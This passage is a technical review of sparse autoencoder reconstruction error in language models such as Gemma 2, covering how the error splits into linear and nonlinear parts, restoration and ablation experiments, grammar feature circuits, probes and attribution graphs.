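Results from two other layers of each Gemma model (5 and 19 in the smaller one, 9 and 31 in the larger) make this more likely. At those layers, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, though Engels and colleagues treat this result as uncertain because few SAEs are available there. If it holds, it is consistent with part of the nonlinear error at those layers coming from features the smaller dictionaries lack.

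Engels and colleagues also replaced the SAEs' encoders with gradient pursuit, which searches for better coefficients for each activation, while keeping the dictionaries and the number of active features the same. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but nonlinear FVU hardly changed. Poor encoding is therefore unlikely to explain most of the nonlinear error. The SAE could still introduce it in other ways, for example because some dictionary directions are slightly wrong or because 60 active features are too few for some tokens.

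### Predictable error and error the network uses

"Unpredictable" error, also called nonlinear error, is only the error that a linear map cannot predict from the activation x. An SAE always returns the same reconstruction for the same activation, so x still determines the error completely, and we can calculate it by running the SAE.

It also depends entirely on the SAE's output. Let L(x) be the best linear prediction of Sae(x) from x. Since x predicts itself perfectly, the best linear prediction of x − Sae(x) is x − L(x). Subtracting this from the error leaves

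NonlinearError(x) = L(x) − Sae(x)

So nonlinear error is the part of the reconstruction that is not linear in x, with its sign reversed. An SAE can have nonlinear error without adding anything spurious to its reconstruction. In the calculation with evenly spread features, the SAE reconstructed every feature in its dictionary perfectly, but its output was still not a linear function of x. A bad SAE can also have a low nonlinear FVU. An SAE that always returned the average activation would explain none of the variance, but its nonlinear FVU would be 0 because its whole error would be linear.

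Engels and colleagues found that a linear map could predict 50% of the nonlinear error when it took the reconstruction as input instead of the activation. They warn that this result may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. The result still shows how much the label "nonlinear" depends on which vector the regression takes as input.

Whether later layers use a piece of error is a separate question from whether a linear map can predict it. The table gives examples of all four combinations.

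| | Later layers use it | Later layers do not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly predictable | An absent feature with a direction of its own | Noise in directions that no later layer reads, such as y4 in the earlier example |
| Not linearly predictable | An absent feature that shares directions with learned ones, a faint feature that the SAE drops, or a feature stored in nonlinear form | A feature that the SAE wrongly switches on, or noise that shares directions with learned features |

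Information that an earlier layer wrote and no later layer uses would belong in the top right cell. It might take up a large part of the activation, and a linear map might recover it perfectly, yet removing it would not change the network's output. A high R² for the error vector therefore does not show that the SAE has missed anything the network uses.

Features stored in nonlinear form belong in the bottom left. Engels and colleagues cite work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who found "onion-like" features in recurrent networks that no linear subspace contains. To see how a linear map can miss information stored nonlinearly, suppose an activation holds 0.31 along one direction, where the 3 and the 1 are separate pieces of information, and the SAE captures the first digit but drops the second. Across all pairs of digits, the best linear map from the full number explains only 1% of the variance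 in the second digit, though a later layer could still recover that digit exactly with a nonlinear rule. If Gemma stores anything this way, it would appear as nonlinear error in the regressions, and Engels and colleagues would wrongly attribute it to the SAE.

Such a feature would support Smolensky's thesis, but the SAE's own mistakes would not. Both would count as nonlinear error, so the size of the nonlinear error is not direct evidence for or against the thesis.

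Each part's variance does not show how important that part is either. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error does not directly measure whether a particular piece of information can still be read from a reconstruction. The 0.064 of variance in the persistent linear error could matter more to Gemma's predictions than the 0.122 in the nonlinear error, or neither might matter. To find out, an experimenter has to put each part back into the running model separately and compare the model's predictions.

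## What each part of the error does to the model's predictions

Engels and colleagues ran this test at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced every activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error, then ran the later layers on the result. They did this for every Gemma Scope SAE at that layer with either about 60 active features or 16,384 dictionary features. Each part of the error recovered lost performance roughly in line with its size, though the linear error perhaps recovered slightly more than expected.

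Their scale sets the loss with the plain reconstruction at 0% and the loss with the original activation at 100%. This is stricter than the usual "loss recovered" metric, which sets 0% at the loss under zero ablation, a weak baseline that inflates the score.

Engels and colleagues measured each part's size by its average length and by its share of the missing variance. For the smallest dictionary, the curves they fitted at layer 20 put 61% of the error's variance in the linear part and 39% in the nonlinear part. Because length grows with the square root of variance, the linear part is about 78% as long as the whole error, and the nonlinear part about 63%. For the nonlinear part, a recovery between 39% and 63% would therefore be roughly proportional to its size.

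### Restoring one part means deleting the other

The reconstruction and the two parts of the error add up to x, which gives

Sae(x) + NonlinearError(x) = x − LinearError(x)

Sae(x) + LinearError(x) = x − NonlinearError(x)

Adding the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction is therefore the same as deleting the linear error from the original activation. If adding back the nonlinear error recovers 39% of the loss, then deleting the linear error alone causes the remaining 61%.

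The results contradict the simplest version of the noise explanation, that the network ignores the nonlinear error. If it did, restoring that error would recover almost nothing, and restoring the linear error alone would recover almost everything, but neither happened. Restoring the nonlinear error also removes the SAE's own mistakes, though, so the recovery does not show that this error carries anything the network uses.

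The damage from deleting the linear error is easier to interpret. The remaining activation, x − LinearError(x), is a fixed linear function of x. If the SAE's mistakes are mostly nonlinear, as Engels and colleagues suppose, few of them enter this activation, and most of the damage comes from weakening directions that later layers use. This is the experiment's best evidence that the network uses part of the error.

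Worse predictions after deleting the linear error do not show that the dictionary lacks the directions in that error. An SAE also produces linear error when it gives a feature in its dictionary too small a coefficient, and deleting that error weakens the feature. The deletion might also worsen predictions by producing activations unlike those that normally occur in the model.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) runs a more direct test of this kind. It splits the activation itself into a "live" and a "quiet" component and measures the loss when the model runs on the live component alone. Because no SAE is involved, the result isolates the effect on the loss of dropping the quiet component.

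### The missing control

Restoring nonlinear error might also help simply by keeping the activation within the range the model is used to, regardless of the error's content. A comment under *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post about how a model handles grammar, suggests that this could explain the results of a similar experiment if only the nonlinear part of the error mattered there. Almost any vector with the right size and spread could then have the same effect.

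An experimenter could test this by adding to the reconstruction either the nonlinear error from another token or a random vector with the same covariance as the nonlinear error. Either vector would have the usual statistics of nonlinear error but no connection to the current token. If it recovered about as much loss as the token's own error, the content of the error would not explain the recovery.

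We can roughly estimate the effect of adding nonlinear error if its content matters. Suppose damage grows with the square of the error, the model is equally sensitive on every token, and the nonlinear part causes 39% of the damage. Adding the token's own nonlinear error would then remove that 39%. Adding another token's nonlinear error would leave the original in place and add an unrelated error of the same size, so total damage would rise by 39%.

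Even that result would not settle the main question of whether the SAE left out useful content or added false features. A token's own nonlinear error would beat a borrowed one in either case, because only its own error cancels the SAE's mistakes on that token. The control can rule out a general effect of the error's size and spread, but separating the two cases takes further evidence about what the nonlinear error contains.

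Engels and colleagues report no such control, and no one appears to have published one that tests the two parts separately. Lee and Heimersheim's experiment on GPT-2 small comes closest. They found that SAE error does about as much harm as better-matched random vectors of equal length, on average across several sets of SAEs, including the ones Gurnee used. However, they matched the random vectors to the covariance of the activations, not that of the error. They also added the vectors to intact activations rather than to reconstructions, and they did not split the error.

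*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a restoration test that splits the error differently, into a part along the gradient of the model's prediction, which is the direction in which a small change has the most effect, and a part at right angles to it. The reconstructions gave a lower cross-entropy loss than the original activations, and the paper attributes the improvement to removing the part at right angles. If so, that part of the original activations was making the model's predictions worse. The result concerns the paper's own autoencoder and may not hold for Gemma Scope, where inserting the reconstruction raises the loss.

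### Training new autoencoders on each part

If part of the error consists of features that the SAE has not learned, a new SAE should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues tested this by training one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error, using about 100 million tokens. The errors came from a layer 20 SAE with 16,384 features, about 60 of them active per token. They chose this SAE because its linear and nonlinear errors are about the same size.

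The SAE trained on the linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error reached about 0.59. Both did much worse than the original SAE did on whole activations, where the fitted curve gives 0.31.

To test how interpretable the new features were, Engels and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B examples of text on which a feature was active and had it write an explanation. The model then predicted from the explanation alone whether the feature was active on other passages. Across 1,000 random features from each SAE, the predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear error. The gap was similar for strong and weak activations.

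Engels and colleagues also returned to the regression that predicts a vector's squared length from x, which should work well if the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features. Across 329 SAEs, it predicted the squared length of x almost perfectly, and it predicted that of the nonlinear error notably less well than that of the linear error. They conclude that the nonlinear error contains a smaller proportion of features still to be learned than the linear error does.

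All three results point the same way, but the linear error has an advantage in the training test that does not depend on absent features. If x is a sparse sum of features, then so is any linear function of it:

bx = Σ wᵢ(byᵢ) + b Dense(x)

The linear error therefore has the sparse structure of the whole activation, including features that the original SAE already captures. A new SAE could reconstruct it well by learning altered copies of those features.

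The earlier calculation with evenly spread absent features shows how misleading this could be. When absent features account for 20% of the variance, the linear error is 0.2x, and 80% of its variance comes from features already in the dictionary. The nonlinear error is

0.8 × (absent features) − 0.2 × (learned features)

In this case, 80% of the variance comes from features missing from the SAE. This part of the error might still be harder for a new SAE to learn, because it also contains a small negative copy of every learned feature. Gemma's error does not fit this extreme case, but a milder version could explain some of the gap.

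The gap is also small for two kinds of error that supposedly arise differently. An SAE can learn something from the nonlinear error, which suggests that this error is not just isotropic noise. If the new SAE also used about 60 of 16,384 features at a time, a dictionary of random directions would leave more than 0.8 of the variance of isotropic noise unexplained. Noise concentrated in fewer directions would be easier to fit, so an FVU of 0.59 does not rule out noise.

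### Better coefficients and earlier layers

Nonlinear error hardly changed when Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, a form of inference-time optimisation. Gradient pursuit adds features one at a time according to what remains unexplained and adjusts the coefficients as it goes. The result suggests that nonlinear error doesn't mostly come from the encoder having to choose features and coefficients in a single step.

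Engels and colleagues suggest that the search lowered the total error mainly by correcting easy linear errors such as shrinkage. If so, a better encoder would do little to reduce the damage from nonlinear error.

The encoder may still be partly at fault, because the search is designed to reduce squared error, not to find the true features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, SAEs that similarly selected features one at a time explained more variance by fitting the overlap between features. A search could therefore replace one set of false features with another and leave the error about the same size.

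Engels and colleagues had more success predicting the error from earlier parts of the network. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for the previous layer's residual stream and for the attention and MLP outputs that are added to it. Linear regressions on each SAE's output separately explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6% to 10% of the total error.

The outputs of earlier SAEs can predict some of the nonlinear error, even though a linear map from x cannot. Those SAEs have their own sparsity rules, so their outputs contain nonlinear information about the activation. The result may arise because earlier components write features that the layer 20 SAE misses, or because SAEs at neighbouring layers receive similar activations and make similar mistakes. The second explanation would also fit the finding that layer 20's own reconstruction predicts half of its nonlinear error.

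In either case, the prediction helps researchers who trace how features at one layer produce features at the next. They usually have to treat the SAE error as a separate, unexplained input. Earlier features can account for up to about a tenth of that error, which leaves most of both parts unexplained.

*ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable component from the activations before training SAEs on the rest, then adds that component back to the reconstruction. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once. The two parts of Gemma's error at one layer did damage roughly in proportion to their size, but the Pythia result shows that this rule does not hold across different kinds of SAE.

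### Adding features for specialised text

The clearest evidence that SAE error can contain useful features that the SAE lacks comes from text unlike its training data. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAE Boost, which freezes an existing SAE and trains a small second SAE to predict the first one's error on a particular kind of text. The second SAE reads the original activation x, and its output is added to the first SAE's reconstruction.

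They tested the method at layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B, with an SAE they had trained on educational web pages, and at the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with a public SAE. For each kind of text, they trained 1,024 new features on a billion tokens. About five of the new features were active per token, in addition to the roughly 50 already in use. The table gives the explained variance and the model's loss with the reconstruction inserted.

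| Model and text | Explained variance before | After | Share of error variance removed | Loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Qwen, Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| Qwen, UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% | 2.464 | 2.279 |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.551 | 0.702 | 34% | 1.208 | 0.995 |
| Llama, Russian | 0.657 | 0.713 | 16% | 2.538 | 2.411 |
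| Llama, UN debates | 0.668 | 0.756 | 27% | 2.350 | 2.240 |

The additional features greatly improve Qwen's predictions on Russian text. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 112 with the original SAE and 1 in 8 with the additional features. Noise could not produce gains like these. If the error were isotropic noise in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, the best five of 1,024 random directions would capture only about 1% of its variance, but the new features removed between 26% and 50% of the error variance.

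A larger improvement in explained variance did not always come with a larger drop in loss. In Llama, the new features removed a larger share of the error on UN debates than on Russian text, but they lowered the loss slightly less on UN debates.

Some of the gain could come from correcting the old SAE's mistakes, because a new feature can learn to cancel an old one that wrongly switches on. Koriagin and colleagues offer some evidence that the new features are really new. One responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the closest features in the old dictionary respond to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. The paper also reports that each new feature's highest cosine similarity to any old feature was generally low. But a feature that cancels an old one points in the opposite direction, so their similarity is negative and this measure would not detect it.

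Other ways of adding features give similar results, which strengthens the case that the old dictionary was incomplete. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 randomly initialised features to the Qwen SAE and trained only those, explained variance on UN debates also reached 0.774, with slightly more features active. Retraining the whole SAE on chemistry raised explained variance there to 0.837 and the number of active features per token from 47 to 50. This removed 62% of the original error variance without enlarging the dictionary, but explained variance on general text fell from 0.719 to 0.448.

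Much of the error on specialised text therefore depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary and the data it was trained on. The model uses some of this error, since restoring it improves the model's predictions. But adding more features of the same kind removes the error, so it does not support Smolensky's thesis.

Adding the chemistry, Russian or UN features barely changes the Qwen SAE's error on general web text, where about 28% of the variance remains unexplained. The new features seldom activate on that text, so the experiment does not test whether the error there also consists of missing features.

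## Removing the error from a grammar circuit

Average loss on general text can show that the error matters, but not what the model uses it for. A grammatical task can show more because the researcher knows which information the model needs and can trace it from layer to layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the error on one such task ruins performance, and restoring a small number of dictionary features at later layers recovers nearly all of the lost performance.

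### What a feature circuit is

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) build circuits out of dictionary features instead of neurons or attention heads. They put an SAE on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and write each activation as Sae(x) plus the SAE error. Each node in the resulting graph is either a single dictionary feature at one token position or the whole SAE error of one activation at one token position.

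The error needs its own nodes because the features alone do not add up to the activation. A graph without error nodes would describe a model running on reconstructions, which makes worse predictions than the real one. With error nodes, the graph computes exactly what the model computes, and any effect that the features miss appears as an effect of the error. However, an error node in Pythia-70M holds 512 numbers, while a feature node holds only one.

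To find the nodes that matter, Marks and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the model's preference for the plural verb:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The effect of a node is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but the node takes the value it has for "The teachers". A large positive effect means that the node carries information pushing the model towards the plural. Running the model once for every node would take too long, so the effects are estimated from gradients. The circuit consists of the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

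### Agreement across a relative clause

Their task that is hardest to solve by guessing uses prompts like "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model has to choose between "does" and "do". The verb must agree with "athlete", but the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

Marks and colleagues found similar circuits for this task in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb forms. Another group marks where the relative clause begins and ends, and helps carry the subject's number to the last word of the clause. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase through all its words.

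They score a circuit by its faithfulness. They replace every node outside the circuit with its average value over the dataset, which they call mean ablation, and compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the score after averaging every node. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the averages scores 0. They leave out the first third of the circuit, because early layers mostly process specific words and the test sentences use different ones.

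Across four kinds of agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia, and about 500 did in Gemma. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and about 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance. That comparison may be out of date, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neuron circuits as sparse and faithful as SAE circuits. Neurons also leave no error, because together they describe the activation completely.

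The figures of 100 and 500 nodes include error nodes. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error nodes "severely disrupts the model", and adding more features could not restore the circuit to full performance. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Pythia-70M with a different way of estimating which nodes matter, so the pattern probably does not depend on how the researchers chose the circuit.

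In a 2024 draft, Marks and colleagues reported that their Pythia SAEs left only 1 to 15% of the variance unexplained. They also found that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs. At least part of the error's importance in these circuits therefore comes from the quality of the SAEs, not from a limit on what features can describe.

The error could not do the task alone either. Ablating a few feature nodes from a circuit eliminated performance, even with every error node left in place. The model therefore needs both the features and the error, as it would if they were successive steps in one computation.

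### Repairing the damage with later features

Taras Kutsyk, Tim Hua and colleagues tested this idea in a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They ran the relative-clause task on Gemma 2 2B, whose 26 layers are numbered 0 to 25, using Gemma Scope SAEs.

They first reproduced the finding that residual-stream errors matter most, and then found a problem with the faithfulness score. It divides by the difference between the full model's score and the fully averaged model's, which is tiny when the full model gives competing verb forms similar probabilities. If the full model scores 0.5 and the averaged one 0.4, a circuit that scores 1.0 has a faithfulness of 6. A few such prompts can distort the mean.

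They therefore kept only prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb (m above 4), which left 16,433 of 50,538. The faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Few individual prompts had a faithfulness near 0.53, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

In the published circuit for Gemma, attention moves the subject's number to the last word of the clause at around layer 16. At layer 17, the error node on that word strongly influences a layer 18 feature for plural subjects, which is the most important feature up to that point. After layer 18, the error nodes suddenly matter much less. From this, Kutsyk and colleagues guessed that the errors mattered only as intermediate steps in computing this feature and others like it.

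To test the guess, they ablated the residual-stream errors at the last word in every layer up to 23, which lowered faithfulness to 0.13. They then took the features with the highest estimated effects at each later layer and set them back to their values in the undamaged model.

| Features restored at the last word | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The plural-subject feature at layer 18 | no improvement |
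| Top 25 at layer 18 | up to 0.6 |
| Top 25 at each of layers 18 and 19 | about 0.75 to 0.9, depending on the variant |
| Top 3 at each of layers 16 to 21 | 1 |

Restoring the plural-subject feature alone did nothing, so the original guess was wrong. But restoring at most 18 features, out of 16,384 at each layer, repaired the damage completely. Leaving out layers 16 and 17 made little difference, so the repair comes mainly from layers 18 to 21. The result was much the same when the team ablated the errors at the word "that", where most of the other important error nodes are, and restored attention and MLP features as well.

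### Errors that the features could not replace

The complete repair depended on leaving the errors at layers 24 and 25 in place. When Kutsyk and colleagues also ablated the error at layer 24, restoring features up to layer 20 worked much less well, but also restoring those at layer 21 brought faithfulness back to 1. When they ablated the error at layer 25 as well, no range of restored features could make up for it. The model computes its output directly from this last activation, so no later layer can correct the reconstruction.

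The error node at layer 24 is also the only one with a negative effect, which means that giving it the value from the other prompt pushes the model away from the other prompt's verb. An SAE that exaggerates a feature would produce this effect. Suppose the plural direction has strength 3 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and the SAE reconstructs the 3 as 3.2. The error on the plural prompt is then −0.2, and moving it into the singular prompt makes the activation slightly less plural. Nobody has checked whether this happens at layer 24.

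Ablating more errors sometimes improved the result. With the top 25 features restored at each chosen layer, faithfulness was higher when the team ablated the errors up to layer 23 than when they stopped at layer 18 or 19, possibly because the model recomputes any error that is not ablated. After the earlier ablations, that error comes from a damaged activation and can pass the damage on, whereas the average value that replaces an ablated error cannot.

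### Which layers matter

Ablating the errors in a window of four consecutive layers, without restoring anything, lowered faithfulness most when the window covered layers 14 to 17. Windows that began before layer 10 left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, and windows that began at layer 18 or later had very little effect. This is further evidence that the model does not need the late errors once the later features are in place.

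Ablating the errors over longer windows did far more damage. Ablating them at layers 11 to 18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. For windows of this length, Kutsyk and colleagues compared ablating the errors with ablating the ten most important features at each layer. In the early and middle layers, ablating the errors did more damage, although the features had a larger total estimated effect.

They suggest that errors may behave differently from features, but say the evidence is too noisy to be sure. Models also often compensate for a missing component, an effect called self-repair that makes individual components look less important than they are.

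A simpler explanation for mild damage over four layers and severe damage over eight could be that small SAE errors compound, even if no features are missing. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, and each ablation passes it through another SAE. If each SAE weakened the signal for the subject's number by 10% and nothing corrected it, 66% of the signal would remain after four layers and 43% after eight. The 10% is only an illustration, though Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about that much shorter than the original activations.

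By contrast, if the dictionaries at every layer lacked a feature, the first ablation would remove it completely, and later ones would do further damage only if the model had written it again in between. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by measuring how strongly the activation represents the subject's number after each ablation.

### What the repair shows

The early errors probably mattered because later dictionary features depended on them. The errors at layers 18 to 23 stayed ablated during the repair, so the model did not need them as a separate route to the verb. For this task, a few features describe what the model uses at around layer 21. The step that produces those features, somewhere between layers 11 and 18, remains undescribed because it runs partly through the error.

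The repair provides little evidence about why the features disappeared. Restoring a feature such as "plural subject" to its original value gives the later layers the answer that the earlier layers failed to compute. This would repair the damage whether the errors contained missing features, partly computed ones or corrections to the SAEs' mistakes.

A small circuit can therefore look more complete than it is. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that learns which dictionary features to keep, and reports one circuit with 95% faithfulness and fewer than 20 features. The method places SAEs only at intervals along the residual stream, and the model computes as usual between them. The circuit therefore shows which features suffice at a few points, but not how one set of features produces the next. Kutsyk and colleagues propose using a similar method to choose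 which features to restore, because ranking them by estimated effect is crude.

This experiment is evidence that the network uses some of the SAE error on a task that depends on a concept people consciously use, the number of the subject. The late features describe that concept well enough to recover the behaviour. Whether the earlier error supports the approximation thesis depends on whether a better dictionary could capture it, which the experiment did not test.

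### Features spread over several layers

Kutsyk and colleagues suspect that the model builds some features in parts, across several layers. They call this cross-layer superposition, a term from researchers at Anthropic. An SAE works on one layer at a time, so it might capture such a feature only after the last part has been added and leave the earlier parts in its error. To test this, the team tried to train a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for several layers at once. They planned to check whether features that peak at layer 18 or 19 also appear faintly in the earlier layers where the errors matter. The attempt stalled because many of the crosscoder's features never became active and its reconstructions stayed poor.

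The error may instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. Kutsyk and colleagues find this odd, because agreement is such a common task that about 12 SAEs in a row should not all miss the same features. But the SAEs in Gemma Scope share a design and a training objective, and neighbouring layers have similar activations, so they could easily miss the same features. If a feature is faint at all of these layers, including it would increase each SAE's sparsity penalty by more than it reduced the reconstruction error.

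The team thought a third possibility somewhat more likely, that the errors hold features from earlier in training, which the model still uses alongside the newer ones that largely replaced them. But they noted that removing the errors seemed to do too much damage for a mere side mechanism, which is evidence against this explanation.

If the model spreads features over several layers, a dictionary that covers those layers together could list them. The error would then come from training one SAE per layer and would not support Smolensky's thesis.

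### What linear probes find in the error

In the same project, Hua asked whether the error contains features that combine other features. Hänni and colleagues had proved that a wide layer with random weights makes many such combinations readable. Each combination might be too rare and faint for an SAE to include.

Hua tested this with short statements about cities, such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". Each statement has three yes/no properties: whether Alice is the speaker, whether it contains "not" and whether it is true. Hua also considered the XOR of each pair, which is true when exactly one of the two properties holds. No weighted sum of two yes/no properties can separate the cases where their XOR is true from those where it is false. So a linear probe, which classifies activations by a weighted sum of their entries, can detect an XOR only if the activation contains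 more than a separate direction for each property.

The probes took their input from the last token at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. They detected the XORs more accurately in the SAE error than in the reconstruction, as Hua had predicted, though accuracy on the reconstruction was also very high. But they also detected the three simple properties better in the error than in either the reconstruction or the full activation, which does not follow from the hypothesis.

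The cause was probably how Hua had trained the probes. AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks, is sensitive to the size of its inputs, and the error is only about half as long as the activation. On a wider range of classification tasks, probes trained with AdamW again did better on the error. When Hua switched to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, all the probes improved, and those trained on the full activation were the most accurate.

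Hua found no special role for the error in two further tests. Directions that the probes had found in the error were less effective at making the model call a statement true or false. Hua also tried keeping the error and the six most relevant dictionary features while discarding the rest of the reconstruction, in case the other features were interfering. Probes on this mixture did no better than probes on the full activation.

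The results do not show whether the error contains combined features. They show that both the reconstruction and the error can contain information about a property, so finding it in the error does not mean that the dictionary lacks it. Hänni and colleagues' proof also implies that accurate decoding does not show that later layers use the information.

### Information or a normal activation

The comment mentioned earlier, about keeping activations within their normal range, was a reply to Kutsyk and colleagues. The commenter asked whether the linear or nonlinear part of the error caused their results. If only the nonlinear part mattered, keeping activations in that range would explain the results, which the commenter called "pretty boring".

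The commenter suggested that if the linear part mattered, the error might contain faint features that each take up several dimensions. An SAE would need several dictionary entries to include such a feature and would gain little accuracy from it.

Kutsyk found the first explanation plausible but pointed out that it does not explain why giving an error node its value from the other prompt makes the model favour the other verb. If the error only kept activations normal, its value from either prompt would do so equally well, and swapping the values should not push the model towards a particular verb. The commenter agreed that this result made the explanation much weaker but thought that both effects might be present.

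Kutsyk's reply shows that the error varies with the subject's grammatical number, but not that the dictionary lacks a feature for it. If the SAE reconstructs a plural feature of strength 3 as 2.7, the remaining 0.3 is in the error, and moving that error to a singular prompt will also push the model towards the plural verb.

Setting errors to zero instead of their average gave mixed evidence. Zeroing also removes the part of the error that is the same on every prompt, which carries no information about whether the subject is singular or plural. In four-layer windows, zeroing errors did more damage than averaging them, whereas for features the choice made little difference. Kutsyk and colleagues took this as rough evidence that the error holds information about the task in general, but we would also expect this if the error partly serves to keep activations normal. Yet when they restored features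 afterwards, performance recovered better after zeroing than after averaging, which surprised them.

Splitting each error node between layers 11 and 18 into its linear and nonlinear parts, and ablating one part at a time, would answer the commenter's question. But if ablating the nonlinear part hurt performance, that alone would not confirm the boring explanation, because nonlinear error can include faint features that the SAE drops. Separating these explanations would require other additions to the experiment as well.

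A better test of that explanation would replace each error with one from a different sentence of the same form. Half of the replacements would come from sentences whose subject matches the original subject in number (singular or plural), and half from sentences whose subject doesn't. If the error only keeps activations normal, both kinds should preserve performance equally well. If it carries the subject's number, only the matching replacements should preserve performance.

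An experimenter could then test whether the dictionary is missing features by removing from the error its components along the directions of the existing number features. If the rest of the error no longer affected the verb, the problem would be wrong coefficients for features the dictionary already has. If it still affected the verb, the experimenter could train new features on the error from sentences like these, as Koriagin and colleagues did for specialised text, and test whether those features could replace the error nodes between layers 11 and 18.

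## Whether the error changes when a feature is changed

The grammar experiments removed the error or swapped it for the error from another prompt. A researcher can also change one feature at an earlier layer and measure how much the error changes. If the error is a fixed amount of noise added to the activation, it should stay the same. If it carries information that depends on the feature, part of the change should pass through it.

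The change in the activation, Δx, always splits exactly into two parts:

Δx = ΔSae(x) + ΔSaeError(x)

Researchers who trace a model's computation from feature to feature often keep only the first part and treat the error as constant.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Circuit Tracing*. They studied an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was made by their employer, Anthropic. Instead of SAEs they used transcoders, which read the input of an MLP sublayer and predict its output from a few active features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The error is the real MLP output minus the predicted one. It resembles SAE error, but it can also include errors in approximating the MLP's computation.

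Replacing every MLP output with the transcoders' predictions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, a replacement with 10 million features in total had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is presumably higher. The average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but errors at early layers give later transcoders inputs unlike those they were trained on.

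Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that matches the original model exactly on one prompt. It keeps the original MLP outputs by adding the error back to each reconstruction, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes. The errors are treated as constants. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors that normalise each activation, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear.

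An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model reaches its output. The nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the errors and the candidate next tokens. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, and the edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows what an error contributes to later features but not what produced it.

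### How much influence starts in the errors

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on its errors. For both, they ignore the signs of the edges and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt instead of at an error. The completeness score is the share of direct inputs that do not come from errors, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes.

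On one example prompt, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, meaning that errors supplied 20% of the direct inputs but 39% of the influence on the output began in them. The share of influence is higher because influence passes through several steps. If errors supply 20% of the input at each step, 64% of the influence traces back through two steps without reaching an error. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which makes the paths longer, completeness on the same prompt was 0.78 but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Because the scores ignore signs, two errors that cancel out still count as influential.

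Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter" and attribute it partly to dictionaries too small for every concept the model represents. They identified mechanisms in their main examples despite the errors. But when they gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace why the model refused. They think the prompt was too unusual for the transcoder. This fits Koriagin and colleagues' finding that SAEs reconstruct unfamiliar kinds of text poorly.

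### Testing the assumption of fixed errors

The local replacement model is certain to match the original only while nobody changes anything. When a researcher changes a feature, the original model's errors can change too, but the local replacement model's errors stay fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be large. Because this correlation compares only rankings, it does not show whether the predicted sizes were right.

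A stricter test made the same change in both models and compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the predicted change has the right length. The match got much worse over the following layers.

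In this test the researchers also froze the attention patterns in the original model, so attention cannot explain the mismatch. The remaining possible causes are changes in the errors and the frozen normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the normalisation explains why the predicted sizes are so inaccurate in later layers. The errors seem a more likely cause of the wrong directions, but the test did not separate the two causes.

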